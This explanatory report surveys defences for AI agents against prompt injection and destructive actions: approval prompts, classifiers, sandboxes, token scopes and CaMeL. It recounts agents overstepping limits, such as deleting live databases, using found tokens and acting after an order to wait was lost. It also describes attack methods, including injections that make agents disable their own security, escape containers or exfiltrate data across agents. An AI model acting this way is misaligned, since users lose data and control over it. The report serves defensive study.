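OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) that its browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps with more work. The same month, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. It has made a lot of progress since then. One type of direct injection, which GPT-Red's predecessor discovered, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also says that stronger attackers keep finding new threats that break existing models.

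Nasr and colleagues point out that a failed attack doesn't prove a defence secure, since a better attack may exist. Training can make a model very unlikely to follow an injected instruction, but it can't rule this out, because the model still receives commands and data as one sequence of tokens. Designs that don't depend on the model's judgement may give firmer guarantees.

Low attack success rates are still valuable because most current attacks are crude. Help Net Security reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns on the web, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected that organised tools were involved. Someone who plants a stock phrase on a web page and waits is not an adaptive attacker. If 10,000 agents each read a different page of this kind, about 2,000 would obey at a success rate of 20%, but only about 20 would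 at 0.2%. Nasr and colleagues defeated every classifier they tried, but they still recommend classifiers as a limited defence against unsophisticated attackers.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. Many people would accept a 2% chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts if the agent only drafts replies for them to check. Accepting the same risk would be reckless if the agent can delete everything in a company's file store, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

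## Do approval prompts and narrower permissions prevent the damage?

Training and classifiers still let some harmful actions through, so something else has to be able to stop them. An approval prompt lets a person block an action before it runs. With narrower permissions, the account or service that the agent uses refuses any request beyond the agent's rights.

### Telling an agent to ask and making it wait

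Summer Yue's order to wait was only text in the context window, and her agent apparently went ahead after compaction removed it. With an approval prompt, the platform shows the model's tool call to the user and runs it only if the user allows it. This setting isn't stored in the context window, so it still applies even if the model loses all its instructions.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its Claude Code documentation and advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule in the settings instead of relying on a limit typed in chat. A deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, OpenClaw also leaves its tools for editing and writing files out of read-only sessions and refuses to run commands there.

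An approval prompt protects only the routes it covers. For example, Cowork's deletion prompt doesn't cover computer use. An agent that controls the mouse might also click its own approval button. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* warns that these measures don't cover browser automation or other programs that can control the screen.

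### What the platforms allow by default

Cowork, Claude Code and OpenClaw let users choose how much the agent may do without asking. The table shows the main settings in late 2026. OpenClaw's settings apply to commands that run on the owner's machine.

| What happens when the agent wants to act | Cowork | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Manual (default on Enterprise plans) | Manual | `ask` |
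| An automated check decides | Auto (becoming the default on other plans) | Auto (default) | `auto` |
| Only actions approved in advance go ahead | No such mode | `dontAsk` | `allowlist` |
| The action goes ahead unchecked | Skip | `bypassPermissions` | `full` (default) |

A newly installed OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval. In its optional sandbox, it refuses all commands by default until the owner allows some. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends `auto` for coding agents, which is stricter than the setting the program comes with.

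Claude Code also has an `acceptEdits` mode for people who want to approve commands but not every edit. The name is slightly misleading, because the mode also lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking.

Cowork adds a separate setting for each tool in a connector. In Auto mode, an email-sending tool marked "Needs approval" still runs without the user's approval unless the automated check flags the action. A user who wants a prompt every time has to choose "Always ask". Tools marked "Always allow" skip even the automated check unless the connector labels them as destructive, so protection depends partly on the connector developer's labels. Anthropic cautions that an agent may get the same information through a different tool that doesn't require approval.

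### What a person needs to know to judge a command

An approval prompt usually shows the command that the agent will run if the user approves. The command leaves out most of what the user needs to know to judge it: what it does, what it actually targets, what else depends on that target, and whether anyone can restore the target.

At PocketOS, a careful user would have wondered why fixing a login problem required deleting a disk, but couldn't have told from the volume number that the disk held the live database. The `diff` command that emptied a developer's tables would have raised even less suspicion. Craig would very likely have approved a script that appeared to clear only his old test folder.

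An approval prompt would be better if the software looked up these facts first and included them. In Craig's case, the prompt could have shown that the script would delete 55,550 files, that 48,218 of them were outside the test folder and that no backup existed. Claude Code does something similar for its automated check. When a command could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code first looks for such changes and passes the result to the classifier.

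A script can also change after a user approves it but before it runs. OpenClaw tries to guard against this by recording the exact command and, where it can identify one, the script file. If the file has changed since approval, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. This check doesn't test whether the script was safe when the user approved it.

### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither figure proves that people approve without reading, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Testing whether users read the prompts requires showing them a command they should refuse.

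Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. They knew the study was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The published totals break down as follows.

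| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers rarely caught what the software missed. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed (right-hand column).

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. They had no files of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command aimed at a real database, but the low stakes can't easily explain the drop. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and was looking for a reason to replace manual approval.

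Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules let any Python or JavaScript program run, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People pay more attention to approval prompts when they are less frequent and easier to understand. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read the plans. A plan can't reveal every mistake, since an agent may plan to clear a test folder and then clear the wrong one.

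### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to both constant prompts and no prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default on most of Claude Code's paid plans in August. A classifier, in this case a second language model, reviews the agent's actions:

1. The platform applies the user's own rules. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a review, apart from a few protected locations.
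2. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an injection.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the case again with written reasoning.
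4. The agent receives any refusal and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the platform normally goes back to asking a person.

Anthropic measured the two passes on three collections of actions.

| Collection | Error | Quick pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
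| 52 real cases of overreach | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Allowed the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most false alarms but also lets more overreaching actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has changed the classifier's model since then.

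Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% produces many more false alarms than real ones if overreach is rare. If one action in 10,000 were overreach (an invented figure), then out of a million actions the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. A person reviewing them all would find that 98% were fine and would soon approve them out of habit. That is a good reason to send refusals back to the agent before asking a person.

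In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history in the process. The classifier would treat the request as permission to overwrite the history, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

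#### Would it have stopped the known accidents?

Some of the classifier's rules closely match the known accidents. It should block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other access tokens, which is how the PocketOS deletion began. It should also block a command that deletes a folder and everything in it when the folder's name comes from a variable whose value is unknown. An empty variable may have caused the command that wiped the Antigravity user's drive.

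Other accidents would be harder for the classifier to catch. It doesn't receive tool results, so it might never detect that folders inside Craig's test copy led to his live files. It also reads the user's limits from the conversation each time instead of keeping them in a separate list, so if compaction removed an order like Yue's, neither the agent nor the classifier would still have it. The classifier might still stop a mass deletion under its general rules.

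#### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and cautious people may have picked manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

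Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about the project it was protecting, it missed 7%, and it also caught more of the attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. It is hard to tell how much the classifier helped, because the newest Claude models resisted more than 99.9% of the attacks without it. OpenAI's equivalent had a clearer effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19% to about 6%.

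Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands, but someone studying each step of one important change is in a very different position from a tester on their sixtieth prompt.

### A human-approval layer for OpenClaw

In March 2026, Shan, Xin and colleagues tested an approval layer they had built for OpenClaw (*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*). The layer compares each tool call with a list of known safe operations, looks for disguised commands and patterns such as recursive deletion, flags risky actions outside the sandbox, and then rates the risk. The tests used its strict policy, under which anything of medium risk or above needs a person's approval and the platform refuses if nobody answers.

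The researchers ran 47 attacks with six different models, with and without the layer. The attacks included commands hidden in encoded text, instructions planted in documents and attempts to reach files outside the agent's folder.

| Model | Attacks blocked without the layer | Extra attacks blocked by the layer | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 47 (83%) | 4 | 43 (91.5%) |
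| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68%) | 2 | 34 (72%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23 (49%) | 8 | 31 (66%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (28%) | 2 | 15 (32%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23%) | 1 | 12 (26%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17%) | 1 | 9 (19%) |

The top result of 91.5% is mostly due to the model, not the approval layer. Across all six models, 156 attacks got past the model, and the layer stopped only 18 of them, or about 12%. It helped DeepSeek least, although DeepSeek was the most vulnerable of the six. An approval layer can request approval only for actions it recognises as risky, and this one checked each call separately, so an attacker could split a harmful task into steps that looked harmless.

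Attempts to read files outside the sandbox were among the hardest to stop. The models and the layer together blocked only 17% of them on average. One of these attacks created a link inside the permitted folder to a system file outside it, much like the junctions in Craig's test copy.

Shan and colleagues leave tests with real human approvers to future work, so their results show how often the layer would interrupt an attack but not how often a person would then refuse it. If people approved most requests, as Anthropic's testers did, some of the 18 extra blocks would disappear.

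### Would confirmation have prevented most deletions?

In Cyera's review of public incidents, Halamish and Tokarev write that requiring explicit approval before irreversible actions "covers most of" the 65 deletion cases they collected. Their wider claim about all 344 cases also depends on four other controls, including spending limits and tighter permissions.

In nearly all the deletion cases, the agent could reportedly run destructive commands without confirmation, but we don't know how the users would have answered a prompt. If they had been as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, prompts would have stopped about nine of the 65 deletions.

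That is probably too pessimistic, because prompts that appear only before irreversible actions would be much rarer. At the rate in Anthropic's sample, a user would see about one for every 125 tool calls. The request would also often look out of place. A prompt would have kept William Baude's agent waiting until he came back from lunch, and he is very unlikely to have agreed to delete his syllabus. Yue would surely have refused to trash her old mail.

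But the platform also has to identify which actions are irreversible, and nothing obvious about the `diff` command would have triggered a prompt. So the claim that confirmation would prevent most deletions is plausible if prompts are rare, clear and triggered by a command's actual effects. The evidence on frequent prompts suggests that they would not prevent most deletions.

### Least privilege for an email assistant

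An agent without the right to delete a file can't delete it, even if nobody is paying attention. This is the argument for least privilege, but in practice the owner can only grant or withhold rights that a service offers separately.

Google divides access to Gmail into scopes, each covering a set of operations. When a user connects an app, Google lists the scopes the app requests and the user agrees to them. The table gives the narrowest scope that allows an agent to take each action on existing mail or to send new mail.

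| Action | Narrowest scope | What else the scope allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | `gmail.readonly` | No changes |
| Send a message | `gmail.send` | No reading |
| Apply a label | `gmail.modify` | Reading, archiving, sending and moving to trash |
| Archive a message | `gmail.modify` | Reading, labelling, sending and moving to trash |
| Move a message to trash | `gmail.modify` | Reading, labelling, archiving and sending |
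| Delete a message permanently | Full mailbox access | Everything above |

Google's scopes let a user grant an assistant permission to read mail without permission to send it, but they can't limit the assistant to labeling mail. Applying labels requires `gmail.modify`, which also lets the assistant send messages and move the whole inbox to the trash.

Permanent deletion is the most useful right to withhold. In the invented "tidy my inbox" task, an agent with `gmail.modify` could make the first seven calls, including the email that cancels a subscription. Google would refuse the eighth, which empties the trash. The owner would normally have 30 days to notice and restore any messages trashed by mistake. An agent rarely needs to bypass the trash, so the owner gives up very little by withholding this right.

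The owner has to rely on the agent platform to divide the rights further. In Cowork, a user could block the connector's tool for sending mail and leave its labels tool available. This works as long as the agent can reach Gmail only through the connector. But the token may still allow sending, and an agent that found the token could use it from the command line, as the PocketOS agent did with a Railway token. A restriction set at Google applies to any program that uses the token.

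### Rights that outlast their task

An agent that needs broad access for an hour may keep it for a year. A short-lived token limits this because it stops working after a set time. Google's access tokens usually last about an hour, but an app can also hold a refresh token and use it to get new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief who steals the refresh token may therefore have access until the owner revokes it, long after a stolen access token would have expired.

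Short token lifetimes do little to prevent an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS deletion took seconds, so a token that expired after five minutes would not have prevented it if the token was still valid when the agent found it.

Old approvals can also remain in force. In OpenClaw, a user who chooses "Always allow here" now approves one exact command in one folder, so permission to clear a test folder doesn't cover the same command elsewhere. Approvals saved this way before version 2026.8.1 weren't tied to a folder, and the program ignores them after an upgrade. TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0 also added one-time approvals for automations, and that an approval expires if the automation's behaviour changes.

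Giving the agent its own account also helps. If the agent logs in as its owner, it has all the owner's rights, and the service's records can't show which of them deleted a file. With a separate account, the owner can share only the folders the agent needs and revoke its access without changing their own password. The agent can still damage whatever the owner has shared.

In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project on how organisations should identify agents and authorise and record their actions. The paper is a request for comments and examples rather than a finished standard.

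### Do narrow rights make an agent useless?

People install agents to handle whatever comes up, and an agent that needs a new permission for every errand saves them little work. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, says that the value of such agents "requires punching holes through every boundary" that his field has built.

People want agents like OpenClaw to run personal errands. For example, a user's brother asks which iPad the user bought for their father, and the user tells the agent to find the answer and send it to him. The agent has to search private email, which may contain text from strangers, and then send a message. This combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and narrowing permissions to remove any of them would break the errand.

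The objection holds for reading and sending, since many useful tasks need both. A platform can still narrow the sending, for example by letting the agent write only to the brother and not to an attacker's address. The objection is much weaker for deletion. An agent can find a receipt without permission to delete it, and even an agent that tidies files can usually move them to a folder for the owner to empty later.

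Approval prompts can also slow people down. Anthropic says that programmers at companies using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the keenest users may have switched first. People turn off safeguards that interrupt them too often, as the quarter of Claude Code sessions without permission checks shows. Denying an agent permission to permanently delete data interrupts no one until the agent tries to do it.

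### What governments advise

The cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on agentic AI in 2026. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access. Following this advice also means revoking forgotten keys. PocketOS did not intend to give its agent broad access, but the agent found a forgotten key that provided it.

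China's government went further in March 2026 by restricting OpenClaw in state bodies and banks. Keeping an agent off a bank's computers protects the bank's files from the agent's mistakes and from prompt injection, whichever model the agent uses. But the bank also loses safe uses of the agent, such as reading public documents from a read-only account. And banning OpenClaw on office computers can't stop an employee from forwarding work to a personal computer that runs it with default settings.

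## What can isolation and the separation of data from commands guarantee?

When installed on a person's own computer with the default settings, OpenClaw can open, change and delete nearly everything their user account can. A sandbox narrows that access. The operating system blocks programs the agent runs inside it from opening files or network connections outside it, whatever led the model to request them. Researchers have also designed agents that don't let a stranger's text determine which actions they take. Both kinds of limit hold even when the model does the wrong thing, but each prevents only some kinds of harm.

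### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox can restrict an agent's access to files, programs and network connections. The owner chooses which folders the agent's programs can see and which they can change. A platform can separate those programs from the rest of the machine with a container or a virtual machine. A container uses the computer's own operating system but hides other files and programs. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a program usually has to break through more layers to escape. The platform can also block all network addresses except those on a permitted list.

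| Boundary | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on folders | Reading or deleting files elsewhere on the computer | Deleting everything in a folder the agent may change |
| Container | Interfering with other programs on the computer | Escaping through a flaw in the shared operating system |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate operating system | Damaging any real folder the owner connects to it |
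| List of network addresses | Contacting any address not on the list | Sending data to a permitted address |

Restricting which folders the agent could change would probably have saved Craig's 48,218 live files. His agent could have run in a container that let it change the old test folder but only read the originals. The clean-up script could still have followed the links out of the test folder, but the operating system would have blocked it from deleting the original files.

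The same container would not have protected Summer Yue's email, which was on a mail provider's servers. Her agent had permission to use the account and needed to connect to it to do its job, so a sandbox on her Mac mini would have had to allow the connection. At PocketOS, a sandbox could have hidden the file containing the Railway token from the agent. William Baude's agent needed to change files in his notes folder to update the page numbers, so it could also have deleted those files from inside a sandbox.

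A list of permitted network addresses has a similar weakness. In PromptArmor's attack on Cowork, the stolen file left through Anthropic's own address, which was on the list. An agent that is allowed to send email can also put private data in an ordinary-looking message. Blocking the network completely prevents a direct upload, but it stops the agent from looking anything up online and doesn't prevent it from deleting data.

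Companies also build sandboxes with gaps. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM researchers attacked two commercial agent products in 2025. One was an assistant that fixed bugs in projects on GitHub and could run only commands from an approved list. The list left out `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but included `sed`, a text-editing program that can start other commands. The researchers hid instructions in a bug report and used the assistant to open a connection from its container to their own server. Through that connection they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other projects.

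The second product let users build their own agents. Its container allowed connections to any outside address, and files from one session could remain in a later one. Both products had containers, but neither team had restricted theirs enough to contain a hijacked agent.

### OpenClaw, Cowork and NanoClaw

OpenClaw includes a sandbox, but it is off by default. TechSpot reports that version 2.0 did not change this, and *The trust boundary*, in OpenClaw's current documentation, confirms that the sandbox is still off by default. The documentation describes the program as a personal assistant for "one trusted operator". But strangers write much of the text the agent reads, even if only its owner gives it orders.

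The default container is fairly strict once the owner turns it on. It has no network connection, and programs inside it can't change system files or run as an administrator. They see a separate working folder instead of the agent's usual one, although OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains how to let them read or change the usual folder. When an owner connects another folder, OpenClaw follows any links in its path and checks where they lead. Craig's clean-up script apparently didn't adequately check this.

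These restrictions can interfere with ordinary work. Some skills need extra software, and installing it inside the container requires a network connection, administrator rights and permission to change system files. The owner has to relax all three restrictions or prepare a custom container with the software already installed.

OpenClaw also offers a compromise that sandboxes group chats and other secondary sessions but not the owner's main chat. This protects the machine from strangers who message the agent directly, but not from a stranger's email that the agent opens during the main chat.

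Even when every session runs in a sandbox, the gateway, which holds the connections to messaging apps, runs outside it, as do commands that the owner has allowed to run with "elevated" access. OpenClaw concedes that the sandbox is not a perfect security boundary. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* warns that the shared sessions introduced in version 2.0 do not separate the people who use them from one another.

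#### Changing its own settings

An unsandboxed agent may also be able to remove its own restrictions. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. The program usually runs with its owner's permissions and can access its own code and settings files. An attacker could therefore use a prompt injection to make the agent edit those files and switch off its security features. If the owner can run administrator commands without a password, a hijacked agent could also change users' passwords and keep control of the computer.

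The IBM researchers present this attack as theoretical. They ran their penetration tests on the two commercial products and did not carry out the attack on OpenClaw. But Forever Security got Codex to change its own settings, so the general method works on at least one product. Eykholt and colleagues argue that the weakness follows from letting an agent act as its user, and that no single bug fix will remove it. A platform can reduce the danger by keeping its settings where the agent's programs can't change them, as OpenClaw's container does unless the owner connects the settings files to it.

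#### Isolation as part of the design

Cowork runs commands in an isolated environment by default, at first in a local virtual machine and now on Anthropic's servers. This should prevent a faulty script from wiping the user's whole drive, which an agent reportedly did to the Antigravity user. But the agent can still damage folders the user has connected, and computer use works outside the isolated environment.

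Claude Code has an optional sandbox. Anthropic says that if a required component is missing, the program shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless the user has set it to stop instead. A user who misses the warning could believe that the sandbox is on when it isn't.

NanoClaw is a smaller alternative to OpenClaw that runs its agent in a container by design. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes it as a sandboxed assistant built for simplicity, and calls OpenClaw-like agents insecure by default because the same loop combines untrusted text, independent action, extensions and privileged access. The paper proposes a design and does not test NanoClaw. NanoClaw's container should protect the rest of the computer better than an unsandboxed OpenClaw installation does, but the agent can still damage anything the owner connects to it, such as a mail account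 or a folder of contracts.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the email

A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but an attacker can still choose what the agent does within those limits. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from adding actions to the agent's plan.

CaMeL builds on an idea that Willison had proposed two years earlier and describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). He suggested using two language models, a privileged one that would receive the user's request and have access to tools, and a quarantined one that would read untrusted content and have no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan and tracks where information came from.

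Suppose a user types "send the report to the address in Bob's email". The agent then works as follows:

1. The privileged model, or planner, receives the request and descriptions of the available tools. It hasn't seen Bob's email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. The interpreter runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner.
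3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, or reader, and asks for an address. The reader must return its answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities. The address came from the email, so it receives the email's untrusted label.
5. Before the interpreter sends the report, it checks a policy, a rule that a person has written for the email tool. The rule might allow sending only to trusted addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

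The planner's program might look like this, in simplified form:

```
message = find_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", message)
report  = get_file("report.pdf")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

Now suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files. Even if the reader tries to follow it, the files are safe from this instruction. The reader has no tools and can only return an address. The planner never receives the instruction, and its program contains no delete command.

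This property is called control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. Model training makes an injected deletion less likely, while control-flow integrity prevents it unless the planner included the deletion or the interpreter has a bug.

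The guarantee also depends on the user's request being trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that an attacker could persuade a user to submit a malicious prompt. A skill written by a stranger raises the same problem if the platform gives its text to the planner, because hidden instructions in the text could become part of the plan.

### The false address

The attacker doesn't have to add an action if the user has already asked for one that the attacker can exploit. Suppose the hidden text says that Bob has moved to a new address, which belongs to the attacker. The reader returns that address, and the program's last line sends the report there, even though the agent has followed the original plan exactly. DeepMind's researchers identified this flaw in Willison's earlier design and added the labels and policies to address it.

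CaMeL's interpreter can stop the message because the address has an untrusted label. But the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct, so the interpreter would also stop the message if Bob really had changed his address. It can then ask the user, who may not know Bob's current address either and may approve the false one.

A contact list offers a partial solution. If the address in the email matches one the user has already saved for Bob, the policy can let the message through. But people often ask an agent to find an address in an email because they haven't saved it. With the right policy, CaMeL can guarantee that the report won't go to an unfamiliar address without the user's approval, though the user may still approve the wrong one.

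Similar problems can affect deletions. Suppose a user asks the agent to trash old promotions, and the planner writes a loop that has the reader classify each message and then trashes the promotions. If the reader receives one message at a time, an attacker's message can affect only its own classification. But if the planner gives the reader 50 messages at once and requests a list of promotions, one malicious message could make the reader list the other 49 as promotions. In both cases, the agent takes only the planned action of trashing messages.

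CaMeL also does not protect the user from a bad plan, which the planner can produce without any attacker. If the plan for "tidy my inbox" includes emptying the trash, the interpreter will empty it unless a policy forbids that.

Information can also leak without appearing in a message. In Tallam and Miller's example, a loop contacts a website a secret number of times, and the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Blocking such leaks may mean limiting how many times a loop can repeat, or requiring approval when that number depends on private data.

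### How secure and how useful is CaMeL?

CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in the original tests in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, according to Tallam and Miller. Other teams that later tested it there generally confirmed that few attacks succeed, but reported widely different completion rates.

*Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 28.3% to 0.4% but completed only 40.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 87.0% for an agent without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a lower completion rate for CaMeL, and *TraceGrant* (2026) a much higher one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports results with CaMeL's policies switched on, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) reports results for CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and without attacks.

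| Source of the result | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original work, cited by Tallam and Miller | Not cited | 67% |
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *TraceGrant* | 1.48% | About 75% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | Not comparable | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | No attacks | 49 of 97 (51%) |

Teams promoting competing defences ran most of these tests, and they may not have configured CaMeL as well as its developers would. That can't explain all the low results, because Nikolaou and colleagues were building on CaMeL and it still completed only half of their tasks. However, they used a small model and attribute many of the failures to poor planning.

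The policies account for much of the lost usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes the same pattern in another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack workspace without policies and 8 with them. Many of the blocked tasks required moving information in ways that no secure policy would allow. For example, an agent can't pay a bill received by email without using the account number in that email.

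One remedy is endorsement, which lets a program accept a particular piece of untrusted information at a defined point. Randori, the system proposed in *The LLMbda Calculus*, uses it and completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies on. But endorsement also gives an attacker more influence over the information that the program accepts.

A low attack success rate alone doesn't show that an agent has the kind of guarantee CaMeL offers. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that a simple filter that withheld tools from the agent also stopped every attack on part of AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 25% of its tasks. It describes a prompt-based defence that let through no attacks in one setting and 1.9% in another. CaMeL's guarantee about added actions doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker words the email.

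CaMeL is also slower and requires more model requests. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of requests, and that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Their estimate uses GPT-4's response times, so newer models may be faster. The reader model can be smaller and cheaper. Willison notes that it could even run on the user's computer, so the company that runs the planner would never receive the private email.

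Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and does not claim to have solved prompt injection. A company with hundreds of tools might need hundreds of rules, and an individual user is unlikely to write any. Asking for approval instead brings back approval fatigue.

### Plans that involve several agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent got the applicants' details from a database agent, then passed the summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

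The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent included the text in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted instructions. The notification agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted data separately, much as a parameterised query does for a database. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates are close, but an attacker who knows about the weakness in separate CaMeL agents could target it deliberately, as the researchers did. Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest with the strongest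 models.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the entire plan before the agent acts. CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it, which makes it hard to enforce a rule about the order of several calls. CaMeLoT searches the possible paths through the plan for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends the planner a description of the problem and a request for a new plan.

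In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that responds to security alerts. One plan cut a computer off from the network without first getting approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so this isn't a general comparison of the two systems. An owner could use a similar rule to require a backup before any deletion.

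Some facts aren't available when the agent makes its plan. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for tools, partly because it can't determine in advance who will have access to a shared file. Similarly, checking the plan at PocketOS would not have revealed that the staging volume also held the production database unless somebody had supplied that information.

### Why open-ended tasks fit badly

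A planner can write a complete program for "send the report to the address in Bob's email", but not for "do whatever Bob asks in his email", because the email determines the task. If the platform lets the planner read the email, Bob's text can add actions; otherwise, the agent can take only the actions the planner included in its program in advance.

Programming raises the same difficulty. An agent fixing a bug may have to read an error message, inspect a file and then change its approach. A fixed plan might have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the planner would have had no reason to include a volume deletion in a routine job. The agent would have stopped when the login details didn't match, but it would also have stopped at many harmless obstacles that programmers expect an agent to overcome.

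*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) reviews research on safer agent designs and quotes its aim for agents, which is to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The designs get their security from this restriction, so a later version can't remove it without losing that security.

Tests may also underestimate how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks that require more adjustment as the agent works. A model trained to resist injections completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% of the new ones. This wasn't a test of CaMeL, but such tasks would probably be even harder for a design that fixes its plan in advance.

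*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attempt to extend CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with branches for what might appear, and a separate model examines the screenshots. Another check stops the task if it detects signs of an attack. The planner has to anticipate each situation, and an attacker may still be able to choose which branch the agent takes. For example, a web page could display a false warning that storage is full, which might lead the agent into a clean-up branch that deletes files.

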